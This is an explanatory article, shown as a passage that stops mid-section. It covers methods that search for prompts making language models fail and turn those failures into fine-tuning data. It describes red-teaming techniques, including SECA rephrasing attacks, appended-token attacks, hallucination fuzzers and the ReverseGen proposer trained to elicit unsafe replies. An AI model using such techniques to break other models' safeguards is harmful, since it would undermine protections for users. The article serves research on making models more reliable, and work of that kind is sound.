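# Adaptive generation of failure-case training data for fine-tuning language models

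## What does it mean to generate training data from a model's own failures?

Adaptive generation of failure-case training data is a method for improving a language model. Developers search for prompts on which the model goes wrong, turn the errors into new training examples, and train the model on them. They then search again, because training may have changed the model's errors.

A language model is a program that continues text, and the *prompt* is the text that a user or another program gives it. The model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Sampling* means drawing each token at random according to the probabilities the model assigns to the possible next tokens, so the same prompt can produce a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. *Fine-tuning* is a further round of training, shorter than the original and on fewer examples, that adjusts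 the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Examples written by a model or another program are called *synthetic data*.

*Hallucination* is harder to define. It usually means a fluent output that is false, invented or unsupported by the material supplied, but whether an output is false depends on the source it is checked against. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has read a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not. The paper therefore defines hallucination relative to a stated reference, such as a document, a database or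 the facts of the world, together with a rule for which source takes precedence when two conflict. Anyone who generates training data from hallucinations has to choose the reference and the rule first, because they determine which outputs count as failures.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models hallucinate because training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. Missing knowledge explains only some of these errors. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models a description and asked which of two similar scientists it fit, when one decisive fact ruled out one of the two. Models still made many errors even when they correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Such errors require neither an attacker nor strange input, so a search for failures can begin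 from ordinary prompts.

### The loop

Suppose a user asks a coding model for a Python script that draws a chart. The script imports matplotlib, a real plotting library, and quickplot, which does not exist. This example comes from *LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026). The error is a security problem as well as a nuisance, because an attacker can register a package under the invented name and fill it with malicious code. It is also common. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports invented libraries from all eight models it covers, in four programming languages. A loop that repairs this error has five steps.

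1. **Sample.** Take some starting prompts (*seed prompts*), here requests for plotting scripts, and collect several outputs for each from the *target model*, the model one wants to improve.
2. **Check.** A *checker* labels each output as failed or not. In this case it looks up every library name; matplotlib passes and quickplot does not. The prompt and the bad output together make a *failure case*.
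3. **Generate.** Use the failure case to make new prompts and answers. One way is *mutation*, a controlled rewriting that keeps some properties of a prompt and changes others: a request to chart monthly rainfall still calls for a plotting library. A separate model that writes prompts intended to trip the target is a *proposer*. A model, often a stronger one, that writes new questions or answers is a *teacher*.
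4. **Train.** Fine-tune the target model on the new examples, so that quickplot becomes less probable and matplotlib more so. Some loops store the model's outputs and train on them several times before sampling again. These are *cached samples*, and their *staleness* is the gap between the model that produced them and the model now training on them.
5. **Repeat or stop.** Go back to the first step with the changed model. An *exhausted prompt*, one that no longer produces failures or has reached its quota of uses, drops out. A *stopping rule*, fixed in advance, ends the search or the training, and *held-out prompts*, which never enter training, measure the result.

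*Static generation* makes the whole training set before fine-tuning starts, without regard to what the target model gets wrong. For the plotting model, that might mean several thousand requests for scripts with correct answers attached. Yuan and Qian (2026), in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data*, write the contrast down formally. Call the initial training data D₀ and the data at round t Dₜ. With fixed data, Dₜ = D₀ in every round. With adaptive data,

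Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + A(Hₜ₊₁),

where H is the history of failed runs so far and A is whatever procedure turns that history into accepted new examples. Setting A to produce nothing gives back the fixed case. Their own system, Forge, mainly revises prompts and leaves the model's weights frozen, but the same notation describes a fine-tuning loop. Yuan and Qian's complaint about fixed data is that repeated work on the same instances overemphasises the failures already observed and leaves nearby ones unexplored.

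Spracklen and colleagues give a stronger reason for repeating the process. Nobody can list in advance which prompts will make a model invent libraries or what names it will invent, and both change as training changes the weights. A model that has stopped importing an invented library called quickplot may import easyplot for the same request, or go back to quickplot when the user words the request differently. A dataset written before training contains no examples of the errors that training introduces.

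### What the checker can and cannot see

A registry lookup is the simplest checker. Spracklen and colleagues compare library names with a saved copy of the Python Package Index, the public catalogue from which programmers install Python libraries. The resulting labels are easy to produce and rarely disputable. However, the lookup only checks whether a library is listed, so a script that imports a listed library passes even if the library is unsuited to plotting or the script draws the wrong chart.

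Known answers make it possible to identify failures on a wider range of tasks. Hu and colleagues wrote 500 everyday questions with two options each, one of them tempting but wrong. A typical question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away (drive, because the car has to get there too). With web search and other tools switched off, the error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek. Scoring is easy once the answers exist, but a loop that generates training data keeps producing new questions, and each needs an answer somebody can trust. If a teacher model supplies the answers, its mistakes end up in the training labels.

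A bare comparison with the known answer also treats "I don't know" and a confident falsehood as the same failure. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue that only the confident falsehood should count as hallucination, and report that just 35% of the recent papers they audited define it that way. They also show why a model's answer to a single wording is weak evidence of what it knows. Their test asks the same question in about ten paraphrases that add no hints. If the model answers any of them correctly, they call the error a semantic illusion, meaning that the model can produce the fact but applied it inconsistently. If every reply is wrong and none expresses doubt, they call it a confabulation, and the knowledge is probably absent or inaccessible. Labels from ten paraphrases agreed well with labels from the full pool of thirty (a Cohen's kappa of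 about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). The difference should matter when writing training examples, because correcting a confabulation probably requires a fact from outside the model, while correcting a semantic illusion requires more reliable use of a fact the model can already produce.

When there is neither a registry nor an answer key, the judge has to be a person or another model. Models are faster and cheaper than people, but they make mistakes of their own. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used a trained classifier to flag offensive replies and warned that it could both flag harmless replies and miss offensive ones. Inside a training loop, a false alarm puts an acceptable answer among the outputs to train away. A missed failure is harder to notice, because it never reaches the training set and the loop counts it as a success.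 The errors may also be systematic. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), reward models (models trained on human preferences to score outputs) inherit a bias toward confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, and using language models as judges makes the problem worse. This bias is a particular problem when checking for hallucinations, because they are typically confident and fluent.

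Giving the checker tools helps somewhat. Yuan and Qian use a model to vet new training examples before admitting them. On one question-answering task, they give this model the same Wikipedia search index that the program under test uses, so it can check the evidence instead of relying on memory. The search still covers only what the index contains. A loop can repair the failures its checker recognises but is unlikely to repair others.

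### History: from human adversaries to language models

People did most of this work by hand at first. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) collected data for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. A paid writer saw a passage and a target label and tried to write a sentence that the model would misclassify, with up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later ones. Other people then checked that the label was correct. Between rounds, the researchers trained a new model on the collected data, and the writers then tried to fool that model or a group of such models. Three rounds produced about 163,000 training examples.

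One round of data covered few of the model's weaknesses. A RoBERTa model (a text-understanding model of the time) trained on standard datasets plus the first round scored 68.7% on the first round's test set but 19.3% on the second's, where random guessing gives 33%. Adding the second round's data raised the second score to 44.3%, but the model still scored only 20.4% on the third round's test set. The low scores on later rounds are partly expected, since each test set consists of sentences that fooled that round's models. The same kind of model trained without the first-round data scored only 24.2% on the second test set, so most of the weaknesses the second round found must have existed before the retraining.

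Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the procedure into a web platform for language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. They put the cost of an Adversarial NLI example at close to a dollar, compared with about fifty cents for an example from an older dataset whose writers had no model to fool. They also limited the platform to tasks where the answer is a label or a stretch of a given text. Open-ended writing has no ready answer to compare against, so it is hard to decide whether a person has fooled the model.

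*Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams et al., 2021) compared three groups of writers over twenty rounds of data collection. One group worked with no model, one tried to fool a frozen model, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. The frozen model is an intermediate case, because its failures guide the data but the model never changes. Writers kept fooling it at a roughly constant rate, while the retrained model became harder to fool. Data written against the retrained model gave the best final accuracy, though data written without a model did better over the first four rounds.

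Perez and colleagues replaced the human writers with a language model. It wrote questions, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and the classifier picked out offensive replies. Given only a short instruction to list questions to ask someone, the model wrote half a million questions, which drew 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. Training the model to provoke such replies pushed the rate above 40% but made the questions less varied, and 78% of them contained the word "invisible". The paper suggests fixes such as removing examples from the chatbot's training corpus or blacklisting phrases.

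*Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) introduced AdaTest, which has an inner loop that searches for failures and an outer loop that repairs them. In the inner loop, the language model GPT-3 proposes many tests similar to a handful of existing ones, the target model runs on them, and a person reviews the few most likely failures and keeps the valid ones. These go into GPT-3's next prompt so that it proposes more tests of the same weakness. Experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, an earlier template-based tool, and people with no technical background found about ten times as many as with an interface like Dynabench's.

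The outer loop fine-tunes the target model on the failed tests, mixed with an equal share of its original training data, and then runs the inner loop again. This second search provides the evidence that fine-tuning can cause new failures. For example, one sentiment classifier labelled neutral statements such as "I am an undocumented new hire" as negative. Fine-tuning on corrected examples fixed this, but the model then often answered "neutral" to sentences about immigration that were clearly positive or negative. It had apparently learned to label sentences about immigration as neutral based on their topic. Another round of tests exposed this problem and supplied the examples to correct it.

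In controlled experiments on two tasks, models fine-tuned only on first-round data tended to fail on topics they had previously handled. New failures became hard to find only after about three rounds on one task and four on the other. These models were classifiers with two or three possible labels, and a person vetted the tests, so the result may not hold for a chatbot whose checker is another model. The same problem did occur in a software company's model for spotting tasks in emails and meeting notes. After the team taught it to recognise passive phrasings such as "the experiment will be run next week", it began to flag plain statements of fact as tasks, such as a note that the dean would attend an event. The team found this error in the next round of testing and fixed it.

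## How are prompts that make a model fail found?

People can write prompts that make a model fail, as the paid writers of Adversarial NLI did, but a training loop needs far more of them, and needs new ones whenever the model changes. Programs now generate most of these prompts. Some rewrite existing prompts and keep the rewrites that cause errors, while others train a second language model to write new prompts. Both methods can produce questions that nobody could answer correctly, and much of the engineering goes into preventing that.

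### Searching by mutation

Mutation-based search comes from *fuzzing*, a way of testing software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. For a language model it runs roughly like this:

1. Put the seed prompts into a pool.
2. Pick a prompt from the pool and rewrite it with an *operator*. An operator might swap synonyms, reorder a sentence, add irrelevant detail or ask another language model for a paraphrase.
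3. Check that the rewrite is valid, meaning that it still has a correct answer and that the checker holds that answer.
4. Run the target model on the rewrite and score the result.
5. Add the highest-scoring rewrites to the pool, drop the rest, and return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

The score can be pass or fail, but a graded score makes the search much easier. Most rewrites of a question that the model answers correctly will not make it fail, and a pass-or-fail test gives all of those rewrites the same score. If the score is instead the probability that the model gives to a wrong answer, the search can find a rewrite that raises it from 1% to 5% and build on that rewrite.

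The validity check in step 3 is the difficult part. Take the car wash question from Hu and colleagues, where the right answer is to drive. An operator that shortens prompts might turn it into "A shop is 50 metres away. Should I walk or drive?" The target model says to walk, which is sensible, but a checker that still holds the original answer marks this as a failure. If the prompt then enters the training set with "drive" as its answer, fine-tuning teaches the model a mistake. (A rewrite that deliberately changes the answer can be useful for teaching the limits of a correction, provided that its label changes too.)

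A search makes this problem worse than random rewriting would, because it selects any rewrite that scores as a failure, and damaging the question is one of the easiest ways to produce one.

Simple filters catch some of the bad rewrites. Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, apply four of them:

- A classifier scores how grammatical the rewrite is, and anything below 0.5 goes out.
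- GPT-2, a small and old language model, measures *perplexity*, roughly how surprising a text is. The search drops a rewrite whose perplexity is more than twice that of its seed.
- An embedding model turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The two lists must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, where 1 is the maximum.
- A character-by-character comparison removes near-copies, which would fill the pool without adding anything.

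None of these filters tests whether the correct answer has stayed the same. "If tripling p gives 24, what is p?" is grammatical, natural and close in topic to a question about doubling. After filtering and automatic scoring, Moshood and colleagues reviewed 312 apparent failures by hand and confirmed only 19 as rewrites that kept the original intent and caused a genuine failure.

### SECA: rewrites that keep the same answer

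*SECA* (Semantically Equivalent and Coherent Attacks; Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) searches for coherent rewordings of a question that make a model fail without changing the correct answer. In the paper's running example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?", it looks for rewrites such as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?" Earlier methods could make a model get the question wrong by inserting gibberish that no ordinary user would type. They could also tell the model to respond falsely, in which case a false answer only shows that it followed instructions, or change 2p to 3p, which changes the correct answer.

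The method treats this as a constrained optimisation problem. Let x₀ be the original multiple-choice question, x a rewrite, and y* a wrong option, in practice the one that the target model finds most likely. The task is to

maximise log P(y* | x)

subject to E(x, x₀) = 1 and x ∈ X.

P(y* | x) is the probability that the target model answers with the letter of the wrong option. Taking the logarithm does not change which rewrite scores highest. E is the equivalence check, which returns 1 if the rewrite means the same as the original question and 0 otherwise. X is the set of prompts that the proposer, a language model instructed to rephrase questions, can write. Limiting the search to X replaces a separate coherence test, because a capable model told to rephrase a question seldom produces gibberish.

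The search keeps N candidate prompts in each round, starting with N copies of the original. The proposer, GPT-4.1-Nano, writes M rephrasings of each candidate. It may otherwise repeat the same sentence, so the program gives it randomly chosen instructions about verbs and style. The program then computes the probability of the wrong option for every rephrasing and keeps only those with a higher probability than the best prompt so far.

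The remaining rephrasings go to the equivalence checker, GPT-4.1-Mini. It accepts a rephrasing if it and the original question imply each other, it adds no information and omits nothing essential, and the meaning and correct answer are the same. To make this easier, the checker also receives the correct answer to the original. The N highest-scoring prompts among the accepted rephrasings and the old candidates go into the next round. The search ends when the probability of the wrong option passes a threshold or the maximum number of rounds is reached.

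This order saves money, since the cheaper model writes all the rephrasings and the more expensive one reads only the few that look promising. The best score cannot fall, because the method keeps the old candidates. The method needs the target's output probabilities but not its gradients, which describe how a model's output depends on its internal numbers. Companies do not release gradients for their commercial models.

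Liang and colleagues tested SECA on 347 questions in 16 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. They kept only questions on which all seven target models gave the correct option the highest probability. An attack succeeded if the target model chose a wrong option and GPT-4.1 classified the target model's explanation as false or as unfaithful to the question. They counted a question as broken if at least one of 30 tries succeeded.

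Llama-3-8B failed at least once in 30 tries on 63.5% of the unmodified questions, and SECA raised this to 81.2%. Repeating the original questions would therefore have found most of these failures. SECA added more for Qwen-2.5-7B, where the share rose from 10.2% to 36.9%. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-Nano failed on the original questions less than 10% of the time in most subjects, and SECA added at least 20 percentage points in most subjects. It did less well in subjects such as law and philosophy, where questions depend more on recalling facts than on reasoning. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an older attack that inserts strings of tokens, did worse than the unmodified questions on all three models used in that comparison.

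The SECA paper reports no equivalence errors, but the same checker approved the rewrites and counted the errors. A comparison with two human annotators is more informative. The checker accepted every pair of questions that the annotators considered equivalent, but one annotator rejected about 23% of the pairs it accepted, and the other rejected about 32%. The share of faulty rewrites may be higher among the final prompts, because the search favours rewrites that produce wrong answers, and a faulty rewrite does so easily. Anyone who turns SECA's output into training data should expect to discard some of it.

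### Open-ended answers

SECA's score is the probability of one particular letter, so SECA works only on multiple-choice questions. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) extends it to models that read a passage and answer a question about it in their own words. The search may rewrite the question but not the passage, so any new error comes from how the model uses the passage, not from retrieving a different passage. A rewrite counts as equivalent only if a judge model finds that it and the original question imply each other.

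SECA has two versions. SECA-GB (for "grey box") works when the target's probabilities are available, and it maximises the probability of the reply "Unable to answer". That reply is wrong whenever the passage contains the answer, so nobody has to write a plausible false answer for each question. SECA-BB (for "black box") needs only the target's text, so it can test any model that returns text. A judge model checks each reply against five criteria for hallucination and gives one point for each criterion met, and the search keeps the rewrites with the highest totals. This score has only six possible values, so it provides less guidance than a probability.

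The researchers ran both on samples of about 100 questions from each of three datasets, and counted how many originally faithful answers became unfaithful.

| Dataset | SECA-GB on Llama-3.1-8B | SECA-BB on GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| FailSafeQA (financial documents) | 34.0% | 25.0% |
| ANAH-v2 (general topics) | 20.4% | 24.0% |
| FaithEval (passages that contradict common knowledge) | 60.7% | 70.3% |

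In the FaithEval figures, a model counts as unfaithful if it gives the real fact instead of the answer in a deliberately false passage. As in the Sherlock Holmes example, whether this is a failure depends on which source takes precedence. A developer who wants a model to correct false documents would not train it to stop giving these answers.

The choice of score also affected the kind of failure that the searches found. With SECA-GB, 56.4% of the successful attacks made the model abstain, hedge or say that it lacked information, which was the reply the search targeted. Such answers are unhelpful, but they are not hallucinations under the definition that Kim and colleagues recommend, which counts only confident falsehoods. With SECA-BB, abstentions fell to 22.7%, and reasoning errors were the most common type at 28.7%. A developer who wants to reduce confident falsehoods would do better with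 the judge's score, even though it is coarser.

Paraphrasing may not be necessary. Another attack that Sharma and colleagues tried left the question unchanged and appended at most three tokens. Against Llama-3.1-8B, it worked more often than SECA-GB on all three datasets, with success rates between 53% and 64%. These successes are good evidence that the model is fragile, but users are unlikely to type such endings, so the prompts may be less useful for training.

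Two people reviewed 150 examples to check the judge model. They agreed with it strongly on whether an answer was a hallucination (Cohen's kappa of 0.80 and 0.86) and less strongly on whether two questions were equivalent (0.68 and 0.64). Equivalence was also harder to judge for SECA's own checker.

### Searching without a strict equivalence check

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) constrain the search less in *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models*. They instruct a language model to preserve the source material when it rewrites prompts, but no checker has to approve a rewrite before it is kept.

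The search starts with 500 seed prompts on ten topics, each with source material for the answer. In every round, an editor model rewrites the prompt, the target model answers it, and a judge model scores the answer from 0 to 100 with a short explanation. The editor receives all of this before it writes the next version. From the second round on, the target's input also includes the judge's comments on its last answer and an instruction to hallucinate less. Each run lasts at most five rounds for open models and ends early if the score falls twice in a row. The program keeps the prompt whose answer scored highest. The main experiment used Mistral-7B as both editor and target, and Llama-3.1-8B as the judge.

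The researchers ran the search twice per seed, once for claims that the source does not support (extrinsic hallucination) and once for misreadings and faulty reasoning (intrinsic hallucination). By the end, the judge rated 77.2% of the retained answers in the extrinsic runs and 74.2% in the intrinsic runs as "strong hallucination", a score of 76 to 100. The average score rose from 25 to 82 for extrinsic hallucination and from 29 to 79 for intrinsic. Slightly more than half of the increase came after the first rewrite, which suggests that repeated editing finds more than a single attempt. Success depends on the judge, however. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the share of successful runs fell from 71.4% to 46% for extrinsic hallucination and from 66.4% to 39% for intrinsic.

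The most common edit, with 3,595 occurrences, cut source content and shortened the prompt by at least 20%, which can remove facts that the answer requires. The second most common, with 3,043, deleted instructions to avoid unsupported claims or to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. This leaves the question answerable but makes guessing more acceptable. Edits that lengthened the prompt with inessential material occurred only 231 times. Other rewrites asked for details that the source does not contain, such as a fuller history of Mississippi's secession than the passage gives.

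These edits seem to reflect the editor's default tendencies more than anything it learned about the target. When Lee and colleagues had the same editor rewrite 100 new examples twice each without showing it any answers or scores, it cut source content in 83.5% of the rewrites and deleted the safeguards in 79.5%.

The search finds real failures, but fewer than the 77.2% figure suggests. An expert examined 50 of the retained prompts and found that 43 were still answerable from the source, but only 35 of those asked for nothing beyond it. A stricter automatic screen left 219 prompts that were answerable, consistent and faithful to the source. The target's answers to 89 of them, about 41%, still contained unsupported claims. A training loop that used the search's output directly would therefore include many prompts for which the target is not at fault.

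The same study offers the best evidence that the search has to run on the model one intends to train. The researchers took 200 prompts that they had optimised against Mistral-7B and gave them, without further editing, to five models. The number that scored at least 80 was nearly the same everywhere:

| Model | Prompts scoring at least 80, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 107 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 114 |
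| Mistral-Small | 111 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 114 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 111 |

However, the models failed on different prompts. The rank correlation between any two models' scores was between 0.04 and 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. Only 20 prompts scored at least 80 on all five models, not many more than the 11 or so expected if each model's failures had fallen on prompts at random. Some of the disagreement could be noise from sampling and the judge, and a second run on the same model would show how much. Still, a prompt set that is hard for every model does little to identify which prompts a particular model needs to train on.

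### Fuzzers for invented packages and for images

Another limitation of rewriting is that the new prompt stays close to its seed. *HFuzzer* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by recombining phrases instead of editing whole prompts. It looks for coding tasks that make a model recommend software packages that don't exist. It starts with the descriptions of 100 popular Python packages, which a language model splits into objects, actions and extra details. In each round, the program draws one phrase of each type, such as "HTTP/2 requests", "handle" and "styled HTML page", and the language model writes a coding task around them. The target model writes the code and then lists the packages to install. In this example, it recommended the real package h2 but also hyper-h2, which is not in the package registry.

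The score for a task is

(N₀ + 0.5 · N₁) / N,

where N is the number of packages that the target recommended, N₀ the number that exist nowhere, and N₁ the number that exist only for another programming language. The HTTP/2 task scores 0.5. The program then adjusts the weight of the phrases it used, which determines how often it draws them again. A task that produces no invented package multiplies their weight by 0.8. One whose packages are all new inventions multiplies it by 0.95. Even the most productive phrases therefore become less likely with use, and the search keeps moving to phrases it has tried less. It also extracts new phrases from the tasks that caused failures and adds them to the pool.

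Zhao and colleagues compared HFuzzer with GPTFuzzer-A, an adapted version of a fuzzer that rewrites whole prompts. With 1,000 rounds per run, HFuzzer found 2.6 times as many distinct invented packages on average, and its tasks were more varied. It found 46 distinct invented packages from GPT-4o. *PackMonitor* (2026), a study of a defence against invented packages, uses HFuzzer as its main test because HFuzzer keeps producing new tasks instead of repeating a fixed set.

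Fuzzers also exist for models that answer questions about images. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes one with operators for both text and images. The text operators add irrelevant context, add multiple constraints or cite a false authority, and the image operators insert background distractions or extra images. The fuzzer chooses among them with a simple heuristic or with reinforcement learning that rewards choices leading to hallucinations. The researchers found reinforcement learning more efficient. The checkers include object detectors, fixed rules and language models. The operators are meant to preserve the task, but they made the average prompt about 17 times longer, so failures may reflect overload more than the errors seen in ordinary use.

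### Training a proposer: ReverseGen

*Forewarned is Forearmed* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReverseGen, a method that trains a proposer to write prompts that the target model gets wrong.

In a warm-up stage, the proposer learns to write a fourth prompt of the same kind as three examples from a seed set, such as another school mathematics problem. This stage uses no information about the target's weaknesses.

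The warmed-up proposer then writes many new prompts. A program removes those that are too similar in meaning, and for mathematics and factual questions GPT-4o-mini removes the invalid ones and supplies answers to the rest. The target model answers every remaining prompt, and a checker labels each answer. A prompt that makes the target fail becomes a positive example, x⁺, and one that doesn't becomes a negative example, x⁻. Each training pair combines one of each, with x⁺ as the preferred prompt because the proposer is meant to cause failures.

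The proposer learns from these pairs through *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method from 2023. Older methods first train a separate reward model and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. DPO skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly, so that it becomes more likely to write the preferred item of each pair and less likely to write the other. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

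L = −E[ log σ( β log (π(x⁺|z) / π₀(x⁺|z)) − β log (π(x⁻|z) / π₀(x⁻|z)) ) ].

Here z is the set of three example prompts, π(x|z) is the probability that the proposer now writes prompt x after seeing them, and π₀(x|z) is the same probability under a frozen copy of the proposer made before this stage of training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and E is the average over all pairs. The two fractions measure how much more or less likely each prompt has become. The loss falls as the fraction for x⁺ grows relative to the fraction for x⁻.

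At the start both fractions equal 1, so the expression inside σ is 0 and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of x⁺ and halves that of x⁻, then with β = 0.1, the value that Li and colleagues use, the expression becomes 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2), or about 0.139, and the loss drops to about 0.626. Because the fractions compare the proposer with its frozen copy, the loss rewards change relative to what the proposer already did, not simply a high probability. β controls how far the proposer can move away from that copy.

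In the next round, the improved proposer writes new prompts, the target answers them, and a copy of the improved proposer becomes the new reference. The safety experiments ran for three rounds. With a three-billion-parameter proposer, the share of generated prompts that drew unsafe replies from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, rose from 6.7% after the warm-up to 56.7%. Fine-tuning Vicuna on such prompts, paired with safe replies, cut its average rate of unsafe replies on three test sets from 10.9% to 0.8%. The rate was 2.2% when the prompts came from a proposer without failure guidance.

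ReverseGen adapts its prompts to the original target model, which stays the same throughout these rounds. Li and colleagues fine-tune the target once, at the end, and do not search afterwards for new errors that fine-tuning might have caused.

#### Honesty calibration

The experiment closest to hallucination concerns *calibration*, meaning whether a model is confident when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong. The target was again Vicuna-7B, the proposer was Llama-2-7B, and 2,448 MMLU questions served as seeds. A question counted as a failure if the target was uncertain about it, which the researchers measured by sampling ten answers and calculating how widely they varied. One round of failure guidance raised the share of uncertain questions from 14.3% to 23.8%.

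GPT-4o-mini supplied the answers for fine-tuning, and the researchers added "I am unsure" to its answers to uncertain questions. A question counted as uncertain if its uncertainty was above the median for the human-written data. The main measure was average precision. To compute it, the researchers ranked the model's answers from most to least confident, calculated the share of correct answers above each cut-off, and averaged the results. The score is high if the correct answers come first.

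| Training questions | Number | Average precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 2,448 | 0.701 | 48.15% |
| Generated without failure guidance | 2,448 | 0.685 | 44.46% |
| Generated with failure guidance | 2,448 | 0.703 | 44.91% |
| Generated without failure guidance | 10,000 | 0.729 | 46.80% |
| Generated with failure guidance | 10,000 | 0.763 | 48.03% |

At equal size, the guided questions matched the human-written ones on calibration but left the model about three points less accurate. With 10,000 questions, calibration was clearly better and accuracy was nearly as high. The number of questions mattered more than guidance. Moving from 2,448 to 10,000 questions added 0.044 without guidance and 0.060 with it, while guidance added 0.018 at the smaller size and 0.034 at the larger. The experiment shows that one can generate more questions, and that guidance helps somewhat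 when the number is the same. It has no human-written set of 10,000, so it cannot show that generated questions are better than human-written ones.

#### Mathematics

In mathematics, failure guidance made little difference. Each method supplied 7,903 problems to train the target model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the model scored 79.89% before training, 81.44% after training on the warmed-up proposer's problems, and 80.93% after training on the failure-guided proposer's problems. On GSM-Plus, a harder variant, the scores were 58.78%, 59.00% and 59.31%. Compared with the warmed-up proposer, guidance lowered the GSM8K score by 0.51 points and raised the GSM-Plus score by 0.31 points.

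One reason may be the choice of seed problems. To save time, Li and colleagues started from 10,000 problems that the target had already failed to solve. The proposer "without failure guidance" had therefore learned to imitate problems that were hard for this model, so the comparison measures only what the later preference training adds. The researchers suggest two other explanations: existing tests may not cover the weaknesses that the proposer found, or hard problems may need a better fine-tuning method.

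### Rewriting prompts or training a proposer

A mutation search can start immediately, but it has to repeat the search for every prompt. SECA takes around 30 rounds per question to level off on most models, and each round involves many rephrasings. ReverseGen does most of its computation up front. In the safety experiments, it fine-tuned the proposer in every round and then collected 50,000 prompts. After training, a new prompt takes little more compute than generating its text. At the rates from the calibration experiment, finding 1,000 uncertain questions would require generating about 4,200 questions with guidance and about 7,000 without. Whether this saving outweighs the compute used for training depends on how many questions one needs and how long the proposer stays useful, since fine-tuning the target may remove the weaknesses that the proposer has learned to exploit.

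A trained proposer can in principle produce a wider range of prompts, because it writes new questions rather than staying near a seed. Training it to cause failures can undo this advantage by making it repeat itself, as happened with Perez and colleagues' model. ReverseGen removes near-duplicates in every round, with mixed results. Its score for how much new prompts differ from earlier ones, where higher is better, rose from 46.0 after the warm-up to 73.6 after three rounds for one pairing of proposer and target, but fell from 35.4 to 2.4 for another. Mutation has a narrower but more predictable range, and it can reuse prompts that no longer cause failures. HFuzzer's phrase recombination falls somewhere in between, as it reaches new tasks without training any model.

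Mutation has the clearer advantage in avoiding unanswerable questions. If a rewrite is equivalent to its seed, the seed's answer still applies, so only the equivalence needs checking. A newly written question also needs a new answer. In ReverseGen, GPT-4o-mini judges whether a question is valid and answers it in the same reply, so a single misunderstanding can lead it to accept a broken question and attach a wrong label.

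Some defective questions get through. Li and colleagues print one as an example of a question that makes Vicuna uncertain. It gives two cubic polynomials, f and g, and asks for f(g(x)), which has degree nine, but the four answers that the proposer wrote are all cubic. The only correct choice is "None", a fifth option that the researchers added to every question for such cases. Vicuna's ten answers were spread over all five options, perhaps partly because the question was badly made and not only because Vicuna is weak at algebra. Such a defect probably does little harm in calibration training, because "I am unsure" is a reasonable response to a bad question. It would teach the model an error in a mathematics training set, where every problem comes with a confident solution.

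## How is a failure turned into training examples?

Fine-tuning on a corrected copy of a single failure case may fix little beyond that answer. To change how the target model handles similar prompts, a loop has to generate more prompts with the same difficulty and choose an answer for each. Choosing the answer is hard because the true answer is not always the best one to train on.

### LLM2LLM: new questions from wrong answers

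Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024), in *LLM2LLM*, offered an early recipe for developers who have only a small set of questions with trusted answers. These are the seeds, and each round works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the target model on the current training data, which at first contains only the seeds.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on the seed questions and collect those it still gets wrong.
3. Show each of these, with its correct answer, to a teacher. The teacher writes one new question and answer that test the same idea with different content.
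4. Add the new pairs to the training data and start again with a fresh copy of the original model.

The teacher does not need to be an expert, because it sees the correct answer to the seed question. Its ability still matters, because it must answer its own new question correctly. Starting from 74 GSM8K seed problems, a Llama-2-7B target model reached a final accuracy of 11.8% with Llama-2-70B as the teacher and 19.8% with GPT-4-Turbo.

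In a test with 100 GSM8K seeds, starting from a fresh copy of the original model in step 4 gave 23.75% accuracy, while continuing from the previous round's model gave 14.71%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the continued model overfitted to the few seeds it saw repeatedly. It also made fewer mistakes on those seeds, so the teacher wrote 230 new problems instead of 471.

The teacher generates new questions only from the original seeds, never from its own earlier questions. One reason is that some of the teacher's questions contained logical errors, and a competent model will "fail" a question whose attached answer is wrong. A loop that expanded every failure would therefore tend to select faulty questions and generate more from them. Under the seed-only rule, a faulty question stays in the training data but isn't used to generate others.

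The other reason is size. Let n be the number of seeds, p the share of questions that the model gets wrong in each round, and j the number of rounds. If the teacher expands only seeds, each round adds at most np questions, and the total is at most

n(1 + jp).

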